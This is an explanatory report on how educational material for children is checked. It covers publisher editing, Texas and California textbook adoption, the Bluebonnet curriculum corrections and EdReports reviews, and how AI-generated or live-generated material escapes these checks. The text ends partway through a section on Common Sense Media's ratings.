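# Quality Assurance for AI-Generated Educational Material for Children

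## How children's educational material is checked before it reaches them

Quality assurance in educational publishing means finding and correcting faults in a textbook, worksheet, story or lesson before a child uses it. Most of this work happens inside the publishing house, where editors, subject experts and teachers read the manuscript in turn. Some American states also have committees that approve textbooks for their schools. The classroom teacher is usually the last adult to read the book before the class does.

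These practices developed for material that took people months or years to write. A language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce a worksheet or a picture book in minutes. Schools and families use a good deal of generated material, meaning text, pictures, exercises or lessons that an AI model produced wholly or largely. The people who check textbooks also check some of this material, but some reaches children before any adult has read it.

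### Four qualities

Reviewers check each text for accuracy, reading level, suitability and coherence. A text that fails on only one of these can still be a poor choice for a child.

Material is accurate only if its text, diagrams, pictures and answer keys are all correct, so a correct explanation above a wrong drawing still fails.

A text's reading level is how hard its words and sentences are for a child in a given grade. Publishers often estimate it with a readability formula based on countable features such as sentence length and word length. Beginning readers need more narrowly chosen words, so their teachers use decodable texts, which are short passages made mostly of words whose letter-sound patterns the children have already been taught.

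Suitability means that the content is appropriate for the child's age, which is separate from whether it is accurate or easy to read. An accurate account of a massacre in short, simple sentences has a low reading level, but most people would consider it unsuitable for a six-year-old.

Coherence is how well the parts fit together, from the sentences in a passage to the order of topics across a school year. Failures of coherence can be easy to miss because the faulty part may be accurate and easy to read. *More Kids Are Learning to Read on AI-Generated Text* (Schwartz, 2026) gives an example from Jean Gunderson, a reading specialist in South Dakota who uses an AI tool called Diffit to simplify passages and write questions about them. One question asked why a character didn't like playing soccer, but the character hadn't played soccer in the story.

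### One chapter's path through a publisher

Imagine a chapter on the phases of the Moon, for ten-year-olds, and suppose that its first draft contains a common mistake: it explains the phases by the Earth's shadow falling on the Moon. (The shadow causes lunar eclipses. The phases come from how much of the Moon's sunlit half faces the Earth.)

The **author** works from an outline, which for a schoolbook must cover the content standards, the official list of what pupils should learn in each grade and subject. Pearson, one of the largest educational publishers, draws up the outline with its authors, and together they use data from earlier products to find topics where students struggled. Authors catch many of their own mistakes, but they will not catch the shadow error if they believe it themselves.

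The **developmental editor** comes next, and focuses more on how well the draft teaches than on its facts. Electric Book Works' *Modern Book Production* explains that authors usually know their field better than they know writing or pedagogy, so this editor reworks the draft to help learners follow it. Eckert's *How to write an academic technical textbook* describes the developmental editor as the central contact for everyone else on the project, who edits for structure, flow and consistency before passing the files on. In the Moon chapter, this editor might notice that "orbit" appears on the second page but isn't defined until the fifth. Pearson also asks its developmental editors to help authors balance their treatment of sensitive subjects, so the job includes considering suitability. The shadow may well still be in the chapter after this edit, especially if the author has explained it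 clearly.

The **subject expert** should catch this error. Pearson's *The Editing Process*, a guide for technical book authors, calls this person the technical editor, usually an outside specialist under contract who comments on whether the material is accurate and complete. For its college courseware, Pearson uses as many as 250 to 300 experts and faculty reviewers, with at least 20 on every chapter. An astronomer would strike out the shadow at once but might not know whether a ten-year-old can manage a thirty-word sentence.

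A **teacher reviewer** can judge whether material suits the children it is meant for. A primary teacher reading a chapter about the Moon could point out that the vocabulary is too difficult, or that the homework would send children outdoors alone after dark. OpenStax, which publishes free textbooks online, sends each chapter first to faculty who specialise in its topic and then to experienced instructors, who read for consistency across the whole text.

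The chapter's argument should be settled before the **copy editor** starts. The copy editor corrects grammar and spelling, makes usage consistent and leaves queries for the author, such as why the text gives 29 days for the Moon's cycle when a caption gives 27. Both figures are real, since the phases repeat after about 29 and a half days and the Moon circles the Earth in a little over 27. A copy editor can spot the mismatch without knowing which number belongs where. Goforth, who writes for authors about book production, warns that adding substantial new text at this stage may delay publication.

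The **proofreader** checks the designed pages. According to Goforth, the job is to confirm that the copy editor's changes were made correctly and that layout introduced no new errors, such as a caption under the wrong diagram. A false sentence passes if it matches the approved manuscript. If the subject expert missed the error about the shadow, nobody later in the process is responsible for finding it.

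A **classroom trial**, in which a teacher uses the draft with real pupils, can reveal faults that reading cannot. Even if every sentence is true and easy to read, the class may come away thinking that clouds cause the moon's phases. Publishers describe this check more vaguely than any other. Pearson uses focus groups in which students comment on the material, and OpenStax refers to extensive testing of the final manuscript but doesn't mention classes.

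Pearson, OpenStax and Eckert describe college and technical books, and a publisher of primary-school readers may use different job titles, numbers or order. At McGraw Hill, for example, a product developer oversees quality and coordinates the authors and experts, according to *Content Process*. The general arrangement still matters a great deal to public schools because public reviewers rely on it. The Virginia Department of Education holds publishers primarily responsible for the accuracy of their textbooks, and its own accuracy review starts from a certification supplied by the publisher.

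Much of the strength of this arrangement comes from repeated reading. Maryellen MacDonald, a psycholinguist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Schwartz that text for young readers normally has "a lot of eyes" on it, and that these reviewers remove ambiguities that would confuse a child. An adult reading alone resolves most of those ambiguities without noticing them.

### Why a language model can write fluent false statements

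A language model is a program that predicts which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text until it predicts well, then train it further to give useful and correct answers. To write a passage, the model predicts the next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. A true sentence is often the likeliest one, but an equally grammatical false sentence can also be likely, for instance when many people have written the same mistake, or when the training text held little about an obscure fact and the model fills the gap with a plausible guess.

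Kaufman, Woo and colleagues, in *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, cite a 2024 article in which Kleiman and Gallagher say that generative AI does not distinguish accurate output from misleading output. Models have improved a great deal since then, and many can look up a fact before they answer. A current model would very probably get the Moon right. The remaining errors are still hard for editors to catch. A human author who is unsure of a subject often writes about it unsurely, so a developmental editor or copy editor who knows no astronomy can still notice the uncertainty and send a query. Generated prose gives much less of this warning.

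### Four routes to the child

Generated material reaches children by four main routes. They differ mostly in who reads the material along the way.

A publisher can use AI within its normal editing process. For example, an author might ask a model for ten more practice problems or a simpler version of a passage, and the result goes to the same editors and experts as the rest of the chapter. Every check still applies in principle, but the publisher needs enough people to read the larger volume of material as closely as before.

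A publisher's name on the cover does not mean its editors have checked all the material, though. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), a market survey by an organisation that reviews school teaching materials, found companies adding AI features to established programs. Schwartz names three publishers, HMH, Amplify and Savvas, whose products now include tools for creating reading passages. The publishers' editors worked on the programs around these tools, but they have not read the passages teachers make with them.

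That passage came by another route, in which a teacher or district generates the material. Julie Highsmith, a teacher in Palm Beach County, Florida, told Schwartz that her phonics program supplies only two decodable texts per lesson, and that the extra ones she found elsewhere often didn't match its order of skills. She now selects her curriculum and lesson in Project Read, which writes as many matching texts as she wants. She estimates that 75 to 80 percent of the decodable texts her pupils read are AI-generated. Project Read's makers report that at least 100,000 educators use it. MagicSchool, another AI company, says more than 180,000 people in a year used its tool for rewriting texts at a different reading level.

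When teachers generate their own lessons with AI, they do the checking that an editorial staff would otherwise do. EdReports treats the teacher as the final check on what such tools produce, but how well this works depends on the teacher. Gunderson relies on years of experience to catch mistakes like the soccer question, and thinks newer teachers might struggle to do the same. A district office that generates a lesson for many schools can at least have its curriculum staff read it first.

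Teachers were using material that no publisher had vetted long before language models. According to earlier research that Kaufman and colleagues summarise, 86 percent of elementary teachers used Teachers Pay Teachers, a website where teachers sell each other lessons, at least once a week in the 2014–15 school year. So a generated worksheet often replaces another worksheet of unknown quality rather than a textbook, and sometimes it replaces nothing. MacDonald accepts that a teacher's generated passage will not get a publisher's vetting, but she is still inclined to call it a short-term win if it gets children past single words and into connected text, since many schools have no stacks of decodable books. Unlike a worksheet on a popular website, though, a freshly generated one has had no earlier users who might have complained about its errors.

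A product can also generate content while the pupil is using it. For example, a tutoring program might write a new explanation when a child gets a sum wrong. EdReports observes that such tools remove the human checkpoint between the AI's output and the student. The company can test sample outputs beforehand, but nobody reads each new explanation before the child does.

Finally, a seller can self-list a book, putting it on sale in an online marketplace without approval from an editor or buyer. Macquarie University's *Bedtime stories by ChatGPT?* (2026), by the literature researcher Daozhi Xu, notes that publishers, librarians, reviewers, parents and educators have traditionally acted as gatekeepers for children's books, but that this system is nearly absent on self-publishing platforms. A parent who buys such a book may be the first person to read it carefully.

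Against the publisher's sequence, the four routes normally compare as follows.

| Publisher's check | Publisher uses AI in its editing | Teacher or district generates a lesson | Product generates content live | Seller self-lists a book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental editor | Yes | No | No | Only if the seller hires one |
| Subject expert | Yes | Only if the teacher is one | No | Only if the seller hires one |
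| Teacher reviewer | Yes | The teacher who will use it | No | No |
| Copy editor and proofreader | Yes | The teacher's own reading | No | Only if the seller hires one |
| Classroom trial | Sometimes | The lesson itself | The pupil's own session | No |

### How many teachers use AI

Surveys give the best measure of how much AI-generated material reaches children through teachers. In spring 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, asked a national sample of 9,126 public school teachers of English, mathematics and science whether they had used AI tools for planning or teaching that school year. Kaufman and colleagues report that a quarter had. The question counted adaptive learning systems such as Khan Academy and voice assistants such as Alexa as AI, so some of these teachers may never have generated anything. A somewhat closer figure for generated material is the 1,883 teachers, about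 21 percent of the sample, who reported using AI to plan their lessons.

Eighteen percent of elementary teachers reported using AI, compared with 34 percent of those teaching grades 6 to 12. Use was also higher in the schools with the fewest poor pupils. By contrast, use of Teachers Pay Teachers and similar websites between 2015 and 2017 rose fastest among teachers in schools with more low-income pupils, English learners and pupils with disabilities. RAND's researchers suspected that those teachers lacked good materials for their pupils. If they were right, the early gap in AI use between poorer and wealthier schools may not last.

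A year later the overall figure had more than doubled. RAND's next survey found that 53 percent of English, mathematics and science teachers were using AI for planning or teaching in spring 2025 (Route Fifty, *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds*, 2025). Gallup found similar use that spring when it asked 2,232 teachers about nine kinds of task, with 32 percent using AI at least weekly and another 28 percent less often. Education Week (2026) attributes part of the rise to training, and reports that half of teachers had attended at least one session on using AI in their work by autumn 2025.

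Since then the share of teachers using AI seems to have stopped growing. Brenan (2026) reports in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* that 59 percent of educators used AI tools last year, which Utecht (2026) specifies in *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It* as the 2025–26 school year. Gallup's earlier figure was for teachers and this one is for educators, so the two are not strictly comparable. But Langreo (2026) reports the same levelling off in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*, based on a separate survey by Education Week's research centre. These surveys counted how many people used AI, so they don't show an increase when a teacher goes from one generated worksheet a month in 2025 to five a week now.

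Few public school teachers have formal guidance on using AI tools, let alone on checking their output. Ash and Senseman, in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, surveyed 2,069 public school teachers in February and March 2026 about ten tasks they might use AI for. Eighteen percent had formal guidance from school administrators on at least one task, 48 percent had only informal guidance, and 34 percent had none.

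## State committees that approve textbooks

Some American states review a publisher's finished product before their schools can buy it, or before schools can use state money to buy it. Educators call this approval "adoption". A committee usually scores the material, and a public board then votes on it.

Texas is a good example because it publishes its procedure step by step and the procedure has recently had a hard test. In 2023 the state legislature ordered an annual process called Instructional Materials Review and Approval. The Texas Education Agency, the state's education department, recruits the reviewers and organises their work. The State Board of Education, which has 15 elected members, approves the rules and votes on the products. The agency's *Instructional Materials Review and Approval (IMRA) Process* (2026) divides the process into 58 steps.

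It takes a long time. Publishers received the call for the 2026 round in September 2025, in the Texas Education Agency's *Request for Instructional Materials (RFIM)* (2025), and the earliest that a school can use an approved product is the 2027–28 school year. The planned calendar was:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The agency invites submissions |
| March 2026 | Publishers hand over the complete product |
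| May to early August 2026 | Reviewers read and score it |
| August 2026 | Publishers appeal and offer new content |
| October to early November 2026 | Reviewers read the publishers' changes |
| November 2026 | The board votes |
| March 2027 | Publishers deliver the corrected final version |

### The rubric and the legal definition of an error

Well before publishers submit anything, agency staff draft a scoring rubric for each subject. Regional education service centers run focus groups on the draft, and the public can comment. The agency then publishes a second draft, and the board must approve the final version. Publishers can write or revise their products to fit the approved rubric.

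Half of the rubric covers how well the material helps teachers run lessons, follow progress and support different learners. The other half is specific to the subject and covers whether the teaching follows research on how children learn it. The board can approve a product that scores badly on most of the rubric, because it has set no minimum score. The exception is reading and phonics material for kindergarten to grade 3, which must earn every available point for phonics.

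The Texas Education Agency's *Chapter 67. State Review and Approval of Instructional Materials* (2026) sets out the firm requirements in the state's administrative rules. A main textbook must cover all of the content standards for its grade and subject. It must also be accessible to pupils with disabilities, available to parents through an online portal, suitable under a separate rubric, and "free from factual error". Factual error here covers both "a verified error of fact" and "any error that would interfere with student learning", including "significant grammatical or punctuation errors".

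This definition is broader than the everyday meaning of a factual error, since a missing page makes no false statement but does interfere with learning. The agency's request to publishers instead defines an error as a word, phrase, reference or sentence whose information "can be indisputably disproven, including grammatical errors". Under that wording, a missing page or a misleading drawing of the Moon above a correct caption would seem not to count, but a harmless grammatical slip would. The difference became important in 2026, when the agency had to say how many of its own mistakes were factual.

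### The publisher's certificate

Like Virginia, Texas puts the first responsibility on publishers. They must complete a full editorial review before submitting material and certify that they have made reasonable efforts to meet the suitability standards and state law. When they sign a contract, the Texas Education Code (reproduced on FindLaw) requires them to swear an affidavit that the material has no factual errors.

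A publisher's certificate of accuracy does not guarantee an accurate textbook, as Texas found in the early 1990s. In November 1991 Mel and Norma Gabler, conservative textbook critics, pointed out 230 factual errors in new American history books. The state board told the publishers to find all the errors and sign certificates of accuracy, as Viadero reported in *Texas Board Fines Publishers Over Error-Filled Textbooks* (1992). Four of the five did. The companies and the state found thousands more mistakes, and the Gablers then found over 160 that nobody had listed. One book said the Emancipation Proclamation took effect in 1963 instead of 1863.

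The board approved the books on condition that the publishers fixed more than 3,700 mistakes and paid $223,000. Later that year, Education Week reported a second round of fines, for errors in 27 new editions that publishers had already certified as error-free. People wrote and edited all of these books at the pace that was normal before generative AI.

### Who reads the material

A quality panel scores the product against the rubric and looks for errors. Its members can be educators with at least three years' experience, professors, or other people who can show strong knowledge of the subject and grade. The agency rates each applicant from 1 to 3, and the board member for the applicant's home district can change the rating or veto the applicant. If too few people apply, the agency can shrink a panel to as few as three reviewers. In February 2026 an agency official said panels had recently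 grown from five reviewers to eight.

The agency can balance teachers with parents, administrators, university staff and employers on a panel. If the panel covers several grades, the agency gives priority to including at least one person with experience teaching each grade. Professors can serve, but the agency doesn't reserve a seat for a subject specialist. A panel reviewing a chapter on the Moon may therefore be able to judge whether ten-year-olds can follow it, but not whether it explains the Moon's phases correctly.

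The panel spends much of its time checking coverage. The agency splits each content standard into smaller pieces, and the publisher links to the exact place where the product teaches each piece. Reviewers open the link and accept or reject it. The rubric works similarly, with the publisher giving at least two examples for each point of guidance. This lets the panel review a huge product in one summer, but the publisher decides where reviewers look first. Pages that no link points to probably get a quicker reading. A chapter that wrongly attributes the Moon's phases to the Earth's shadow would also pass the coverage check, because it does teach the phases.

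To keep reviewers independent, Texas bars them from accepting gifts or meals from publishers or communicating with publishers about the material. They can discuss it with each other only in official sessions.

A second panel, made up of three people, judges suitability. The quality panel is meant to bring expertise, but the only fixed qualification for this one is living in Texas. Board members may nominate reviewers, and those who do must name at least 40 each. The panels must reflect the board's political affiliation, and no panel may include more than one nominee from the same member.

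### Public comment and appeals

While the panels review the products, the agency posts them online for anyone to read, and for 60 days any Texas resident can report an error or a suitability concern. The window was longer in 2026, when the Texas Education Agency's *IMRA 2026 Public Feedback Form* gave a closing date of 31 July, about three months after the reviews began. The agency publishes the alleged errors, publishers must respond to them, and the board holds a public hearing before it votes.

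Public readers have no assigned pages and no linked passages to start from. The Gablers, who embarrassed publishers and the state in 1992, were public readers. The public may not see the tests and answer keys, though, because a publisher can ask the agency to withhold them, which leaves only the official panel to check them.

Publishers can then contest the results. For each reported error, they must either propose a correction or give evidence that there was no error. If a product covers at least 75 percent of the standards, its publisher can add citations or new content to cover the rest. Publishers can also appeal up to a quarter of the quality scores and replace any passage that a reviewer or member of the public has flagged as unsuitable.

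These appeals improve the material, but they also add text that the panels did not see in their main review. In the 2026 calendar, the panels had about three months to review the original product and three weeks to review the changes. A publisher with a language model can write a replacement lesson in an afternoon, so the second review may become the weaker one.

### The vote, the corrections and the penalties

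The Texas State Board of Education can approve a product, propose to reject it, or take no action. Districts can spend dedicated state money, $40 per pupil for 2026–27, on approved products. Under a law passed in 2025, schools may not buy, adopt or use a product on the final rejected list. If the board takes no action on a product, schools may still use it but can't spend the dedicated money on it. The Texas Education Agency (2025) reports that in the 2025 round the board approved 109 programs meant as main course materials and proposed to reject 35 others.

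When the Texas State Board of Education proposes to reject a product, the publisher has a "cure period" of at least 45 days to repair it. The board's *IMRA Cycle 2025 Proclamation for Proposed Rejected Instructional Materials*, issued on 21 November 2025, gave publishers until 6 January 2026. Those who missed the deadline went on the rejected list. Those who met it were due a second review in the summer of 2026 and a final vote that November, although the state education agency's newer process document puts the final vote in April. A rejected publisher can also submit a revised product. In February 2026, a committee of the whole board voted to take two mathematics programs from the company Kiddom off the rejected list.

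Approval normally depends on publishers making the corrections they promised. Agency staff check that they have, and the board votes on the staff's report. The Texas State Board of Education's *Report on IMRA Cycle 2025 Confirmation of Changes* (2026), an agenda item for June 2026, concerned publishers who had not made required changes and publishers who had introduced new errors while making them. The proposed motion would give them until 31 July to fix these problems, or until the material reached pupils and teachers if that came sooner. After that, the agency could recommend fines or removal from the approved list.

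Correcting one page of a textbook can introduce errors elsewhere, such as a wrong answer key or page reference, so a proofreader has to check more than the corrected sentence. An AI tool that rewrites a whole passage to fix one sentence gives the proofreader more to reread than an editor who changes only that sentence.

Texas can fine publishers only for "knowingly" breaking the rules. The board must hold a hearing and set the fine based on the seriousness of the violation, the publisher's history, any attempt to correct the error and the amount needed to deter future violations. Paxton, the state attorney general, concluded in his opinion *KP-0043* that the board can penalise a publisher for a factual error even if a school district, rather than the board, found it.

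The word "knowingly" could be hard to apply to generated text, because a publisher that never read a passage might argue that it didn't know the passage was wrong. But the publisher swore in an affidavit that there were no errors, and swearing to that without reading the pages is itself a serious matter.

### Bluebonnet Learning

The Texas Education Agency developed its own reading and mathematics curriculum, Bluebonnet Learning. The board narrowly approved it in November 2024, and schools first used it in 2025–26. Districts don't have to adopt it, but the state gives them $60 per pupil if they do. About a quarter of the state's districts said they were using at least part of the reading curriculum, which covers roughly 400,000 pupils. Bluebonnet drew national attention for its Bible stories, and some of the board members who criticised its errors had opposed it from the start.

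Teachers and education officials found errors in the Texas curriculum after classes had started using it, according to the Associated Press' *Hundreds of corrections being issued for Texas’ Bible-infused curriculum* (2026). Complaints that The Texas Tribune obtained through a records request described missing pages, incorrect answer keys and books falling apart. One administrator reported that a story about Carlo and Leonardo was missing, although the teacher's guide listed it and a lesson referred to it.

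In January 2026 the agency asked the board to approve about 4,200 changes. Members postponed the vote to allow more time to read the list, which one member said he had seen only the day before. On 25 February the board approved the changes, first by 8 to 6 while sitting as a committee and then by 9 to 6 in the final vote that evening, which is why reports of the count differ. The agency then had 30 days to update the digital version. Printed books would change at the next press run.

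The number of errors is less clear. The press at first called all 4,200 changes errors, but Jake Kobersky, a spokesperson for the agency, told The Texas Tribune that some were improvements suggested by teachers and that the agency had to submit every edit separately. Colin Dempsey, who helps run the review process, said the edits were spread over more than 2,100 components, such as workbooks and teacher's guides, and that some minor errors recurred across several units.

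Kobersky gave the Associated Press a lower figure of about 1,900 changes, and said it included the same correction repeated in different documents. If so, repetition can't fully explain the gap between 1,900 and 4,200, and no public breakdown seems to settle it. The safest reading is that the board approved about 4,200 edits, and that the number of separate mistakes was smaller, perhaps much smaller. Pam Little, the board's vice chair, counted 547 requests to replace images with licensing problems, about 13 percent of the total. *SBOE special-called meeting highlights philosophical divides* (Sheffield, 2026), an account for a teachers' association, lists formatting problems, wrong answer keys and factual inaccuracies among the rest.

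The agency said in its defence that factual errors were "minimal", but Dempsey gave no number. Kobersky said most changes were responses to teacher feedback or "grammatical fixes, not a result of factual errors". That may well be true in the ordinary sense of "factual". But the agency's request to publishers, issued five months earlier, counts grammatical errors as factual errors, and the state's rules count any error that gets in the way of learning, as a wrong answer key plainly does. By the standard Texas applies to private publishers, the share of factual errors must have been higher than the agency suggested.

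Four other publishers who asked for corrections at about the same time reported 16 edits between them. Bluebonnet has many more components than their products do, and a publisher who checks less carefully will also report fewer errors, so the comparison is less damning than it looks. Changes after approval are ordinary. The Texas State Board of Education's *Approval of Updates and Substitutions to Approved Instructional Materials* (2026) lists requests from more than a dozen companies in the first half of 2026, and another for Bluebonnet. Still, several long-serving board members said they had never seen thousands of changes at once.

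The review panels are not to blame for everything on the list. The approval criteria don't require reviewers to find out who owns a photograph, and no one can tell from a screen that a binding will fail. But a reviewer could have found a missing story or a wrong answer key by working through the lesson as a teacher would. The six members who voted against the changes argued that so many corrections showed weaknesses in the original vetting. I would criticize the vetting a little more narrowly. The panels were good at confirming that the curriculum covered the standards, but nobody had the job of using every page.

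Panels have since grown from five reviewers to eight, which should help. If each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of noticing a given error, five reviewers working independently would all miss it about 17 percent of the time, and eight about 6 percent. The gain shrinks if the reviewers aren't independent, for example because they all follow the same publisher's links and hurry past the same pages.

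The Texas Tribune reported that the corrections required a contract worth up to $8.4 million to print and ship new books and dispose of the old ones. A private publisher has to update approved material at no extra cost to the state, but the state had paid to develop Bluebonnet, so taxpayers paid for the corrections too. The agency said it had fired the vendor responsible and changed its contracts so that vendors would bear such costs in future. Dempsey acknowledged that the board's rules set out no accountability measures for errors in material that the state publishes. The agency had organised the review of its own product, and the board had no outside company to fine.

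### A map in Colorado

In August 2026 the errors reached Colorado. Montezuma-Cortez, a district of 2,200 pupils in the state's southwest, had adopted a school improvement model from Houston, and its administrators took up Bluebonnet soon after Houston did. Board members complained that there had been no public review, check against Colorado's standards or board vote. The board rejected the reading curriculum by 4 votes to 3, and the elementary schools stopped using it the next day, the third day of school.

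Laura DeWitt, the board's vice president, had looked through some of the material on the first day of term and found what she called "robot errors", mistakes that AI had probably made. According to Chalkbeat, an education news organisation, her example was a story about a Japanese man who came to Houston in 1904 to plant rice, with a map that showed Houston next to the Florida panhandle.

The map is wrong, but the claim that AI made it is unproved. Chalkbeat's report gives no evidence of how the map was made. Both image generators and human designers misplace cities. As the Texas publishers' errors in 1992 show, a bad error alone is weak evidence of who or what produced it.

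Texas's 2026 requirements make textbook publishers report campaign contributions, contacts with board members and whether any author works for the state education agency, but not whether an AI model wrote the text or drew the pictures. California's statutory criteria for adopting materials don't mention AI either. No state is widely known to require textbook publishers to disclose AI use, though a smaller state may have added the question to its forms. Disclosure wouldn't identify errors, but it could help a review panel decide which pages to check more closely, such as maps and answer keys.

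### How California differs

California's state board adopts materials only for kindergarten to grade 8. *California Assembly Bill AB1121* (2025), an early literacy bill, summarises the existing law that it proposes to change. Under that law, materials must be "factually accurate" and match the state's content standards, among other criteria. Unlike Texas, California requires a majority of each review committee to be classroom teachers, who serve alongside volunteer subject experts.

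The board must decide within six months of submission, or nine if the volume or complexity of the material requires it. It takes submissions in a subject once or twice every eight years. If it rejects a product, it must explain why in writing. Districts can also use materials that the state has not adopted if they match the standards, so a rejection in California has much less effect than one in Texas. The longer gap between rounds suits textbooks that change slowly, but would be a poor fit for a product that its maker revises every month.

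### What a committee needs in order to work

A committee needs a text that stays the same. Texas publishers may not alter a submission while the panels are reading it, or host it anywhere that allows editing, such as Google Drive. Publishers of adaptive products, which choose each question based on the pupil's earlier answers, must give reviewers access to the full bank of questions, which they can read in any order. This does not work for products that write questions for each pupil, because those questions don't exist at the time of review.

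When a publisher uses AI to draft material and then settles on a final version, a panel can read it like any other book. The concern is whether the publisher's own review was as thorough as its affidavit implies.

The committee also needs someone to hold responsible. A Texas publisher gives the state its taxpayer number, signs a contract and can lose its place on the approved list. A teacher who generates a worksheet signs no such contract, and neither does a stranger who self-lists a picture book. Bluebonnet shows that accountability matters even when the publisher is well known, because the board had to approve thousands of changes and had no penalty it could apply.

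Review panels also have limited time. In 2026 the Texas panels had about 13 weeks for their main reading, and the state aims to review at least 200 programs a year. When more than 200 arrive, the agency prioritizes them in this order: programs the board has asked for, those tied to newly revised standards, free open materials, products with the largest market share, publishers' voluntary submissions, and materials from local school systems. A course that a district generated with AI and submitted for review would therefore be in the last group.

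## Independent curriculum reviews and products that write content live

A district that wants a second opinion on a textbook, or is in a state with no textbook committee, can read a review by an independent organisation. EdReports, a nonprofit whose reviews are widely used in the United States, evaluates year-long programs in English, mathematics and science and publishes the results for free. It has published more than 1,300 reports since 2015. According to its strategic plan, *Trusted Signals at the Speed of the Market* (2026), 43 states refer to the reports when they vet or approve materials or advise districts.

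### How EdReports reviews a curriculum

EdReports reviewers are classroom teachers, district coaches and state subject specialists. EdReports interviews applicants, asks for a work sample and rejects anyone who has had ties to a publisher or education technology company in the past seven years. Reviewers get more than 25 hours of training and work in teams of five, according to LA School Report.

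Each team works from review criteria, which list the specific features ("indicators") that reviewers must look for, and an evidence guide, which explains how to find evidence for each indicator and how to score it. Every week the reviewers gather evidence separately, then meet to compare it, agree on a score and draft that part of the report. Everyone on the team looks at every grade, and EdReports' *Our Process* describes several educators analysing every page. This is more thorough than the Texas panels' method, in which reading depends heavily on links chosen by the publisher.

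EdReports divides its criteria into two or three stages, called gateways. According to the Kentucky Department of Education's *How to Read an EdReports Review*, a program that fails the first gateway goes no further. This saves reviewers many hours, but a program that fails early may get no score for, say, the support it gives teachers.

The publisher can give the team an hour's introduction to the program and answer its questions. The publisher later sees a draft of the report and can send evidence against the findings. The published report has the scores, the evidence behind them and examples from the program, so a teacher who doubts a score can check it against the book. EdReports judges how a program is designed rather than whether pupils learn more from it, since results depend on much besides the materials. It doesn't recommend one program over another.

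EdReports gives an average of 100 hours of review time per report on its home page, next to a count of its grade-level reports. That figure probably leaves out much of the work, because another page on the site gives an average of 150 hours for each reviewer on a series of three grades. At that rate, a team of five would spend 750 hours on a series, or 250 per grade. Reviewers earn between $1,750 and $2,500 per series, or roughly $12 to $17 an hour.

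Even a thorough review depends on its criteria for good teaching. EdReports' founder, Eric Hirsch, acknowledged in a memo quoted by LA School Report that the group was most open to criticism for its reviews of large, comprehensive English programs. Critics called some of those programs bloated and said they only nominally followed research on how children learn to read. EdReports has since strengthened its reading criteria, but it doesn't rescore old reports when its criteria change.

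### Why the method needs a finished text

Before a review starts, EdReports (2024) makes sure that the publisher isn't in the middle of major revisions to the program. The finished report describes one version of the program. EdReports will consider a second review if the publisher makes substantial changes.

This worked well when publishers revised a textbook every few years. Now they update products continuously, often with AI, and EdReports describes its reviews in the strategic plan as labour-intensive and difficult to scale. In August 2026 it announced $23 million from five foundations, partly to make reviews faster (EdReports, 2026). Faster reviews would help with a textbook that changes every term, but not with live generation, because EdReports, like the Texas panels, has nothing to read in advance.

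Microsoft's Reading Coach, a free app intended mainly for children aged 6 to 11, uses an AI model to write stories live, one chapter at a time. The child picks a character, a setting and one of eight reading levels, then reads the first chapter aloud while the app listens for words that cause trouble. Microsoft's *Getting started with Reading Coach* explains that the child then chooses what happens next, and the model writes another chapter that includes those words.

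This is a sensible way to give a child practice, but nobody could review the stories as EdReports reviews a textbook. If the app offered ten characters and ten settings at eight levels, it would have 800 possible openings. Every later chapter also depends on the child's choices and mistakes. Five reviewers who each asked for a story about the same character would read five different stories. They would have no shared text to agree a score on, and a teacher who wanted to check their evidence couldn't find the page they had quoted.

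Microsoft relies on automatic checks instead. Its *Reading Coach FAQ*, written while the app was still a preview, describes filters for hate, profanity, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and a list of words that may be unsuitable for children. These checks cover suitability, and the eight levels cover reading difficulty. Microsoft lists no check on facts, warns that a chapter may not fit the rest of the story, and advises that an adult supervise the child. The app's text generation has probably improved since the preview. The app also has a mode in which the child reads passages from ReadWorks, a reading-instruction nonprofit. An independent team could review that library in the usual way, because every child who opens a passage sees the same words.

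### What EdReports found in September 2026

In its September 2026 scan, EdReports examined what schools can learn about the AI in teaching products. It chose ten companies: four large publishers of widely bought materials, three mid-sized curriculum companies and three digital-first education technology companies. With a consulting firm, it catalogued the companies' AI features and their claims about them, using only information the companies had made public, plus trade press coverage and a published map of the market.

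The scan involved no product testing, so it shows what a careful buyer could find out but not how good the products are. A company with excellent private test results would look the same as one that had never run a test.

Buyers could find plenty of evidence, but most of it was about older versions of the products. Companies often cited research on a program that predated its AI feature, and some put this research on the AI feature's sales page. For example, a phonics program might have raised reading scores in a 2019 trial, when an editor had reviewed every passage. If the publisher adds a passage generator in 2026, the trial is still good evidence for the edited passages but provides almost no evidence about the generated ones.

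Only one of the ten companies cited an outside evaluator's findings on how its AI tool affected pupils' results. Two named an independent body that had assessed the AI feature itself, one for bias and transparency and the other for learning quality. Several cited their membership of industry alliances such as TeachAI and EDSAFE AI, which publish principles for responsible use but don't evaluate products.

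It was also hard to find out which model a product used. Most companies implied on their product pages that the AI was their own, but some privacy policies and technical documents showed that the company had licensed a model from someone else. None of the companies selling tutoring and writing tools clearly named the model on its own site, although an outside search identified two of the models. A product inherits many of its model's strengths and weaknesses. Without the model's name, a school can't look up what others have found about it or notice when the company replaces it.

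Every company said its AI supports teachers rather than replacing them. Some had built in a step where the teacher checks the output, but EdReports couldn't tell whether all had. The companies gave little information on how a generated passage or worksheet would fit the order and pace of the lessons around it.

EdReports also looked for organisations that evaluate these products and found none that reviews the teaching quality of AI features the way curriculum reviewers assess textbooks. The small sample of ten sellers matters less for this finding, which comes from a search for evaluators. Most existing schemes concentrate on privacy, safety, bias and whether products can exchange data. EdReports doesn't review the teaching quality of AI features either, and plans first to study which of its existing criteria still apply when the content can change during use.

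### Common Sense Media's pause

From 2013 to 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit known for its age ratings of films and games, also rated classroom apps and websites on how useful they were for learning. Freelance reviewers with experience in education tried each product and scored it on a 14-point rubric, according to Common Sense Education's *How We Rate and Review*. An editor then revised the review and sometimes tested the product again. The process took between a week and a few months.

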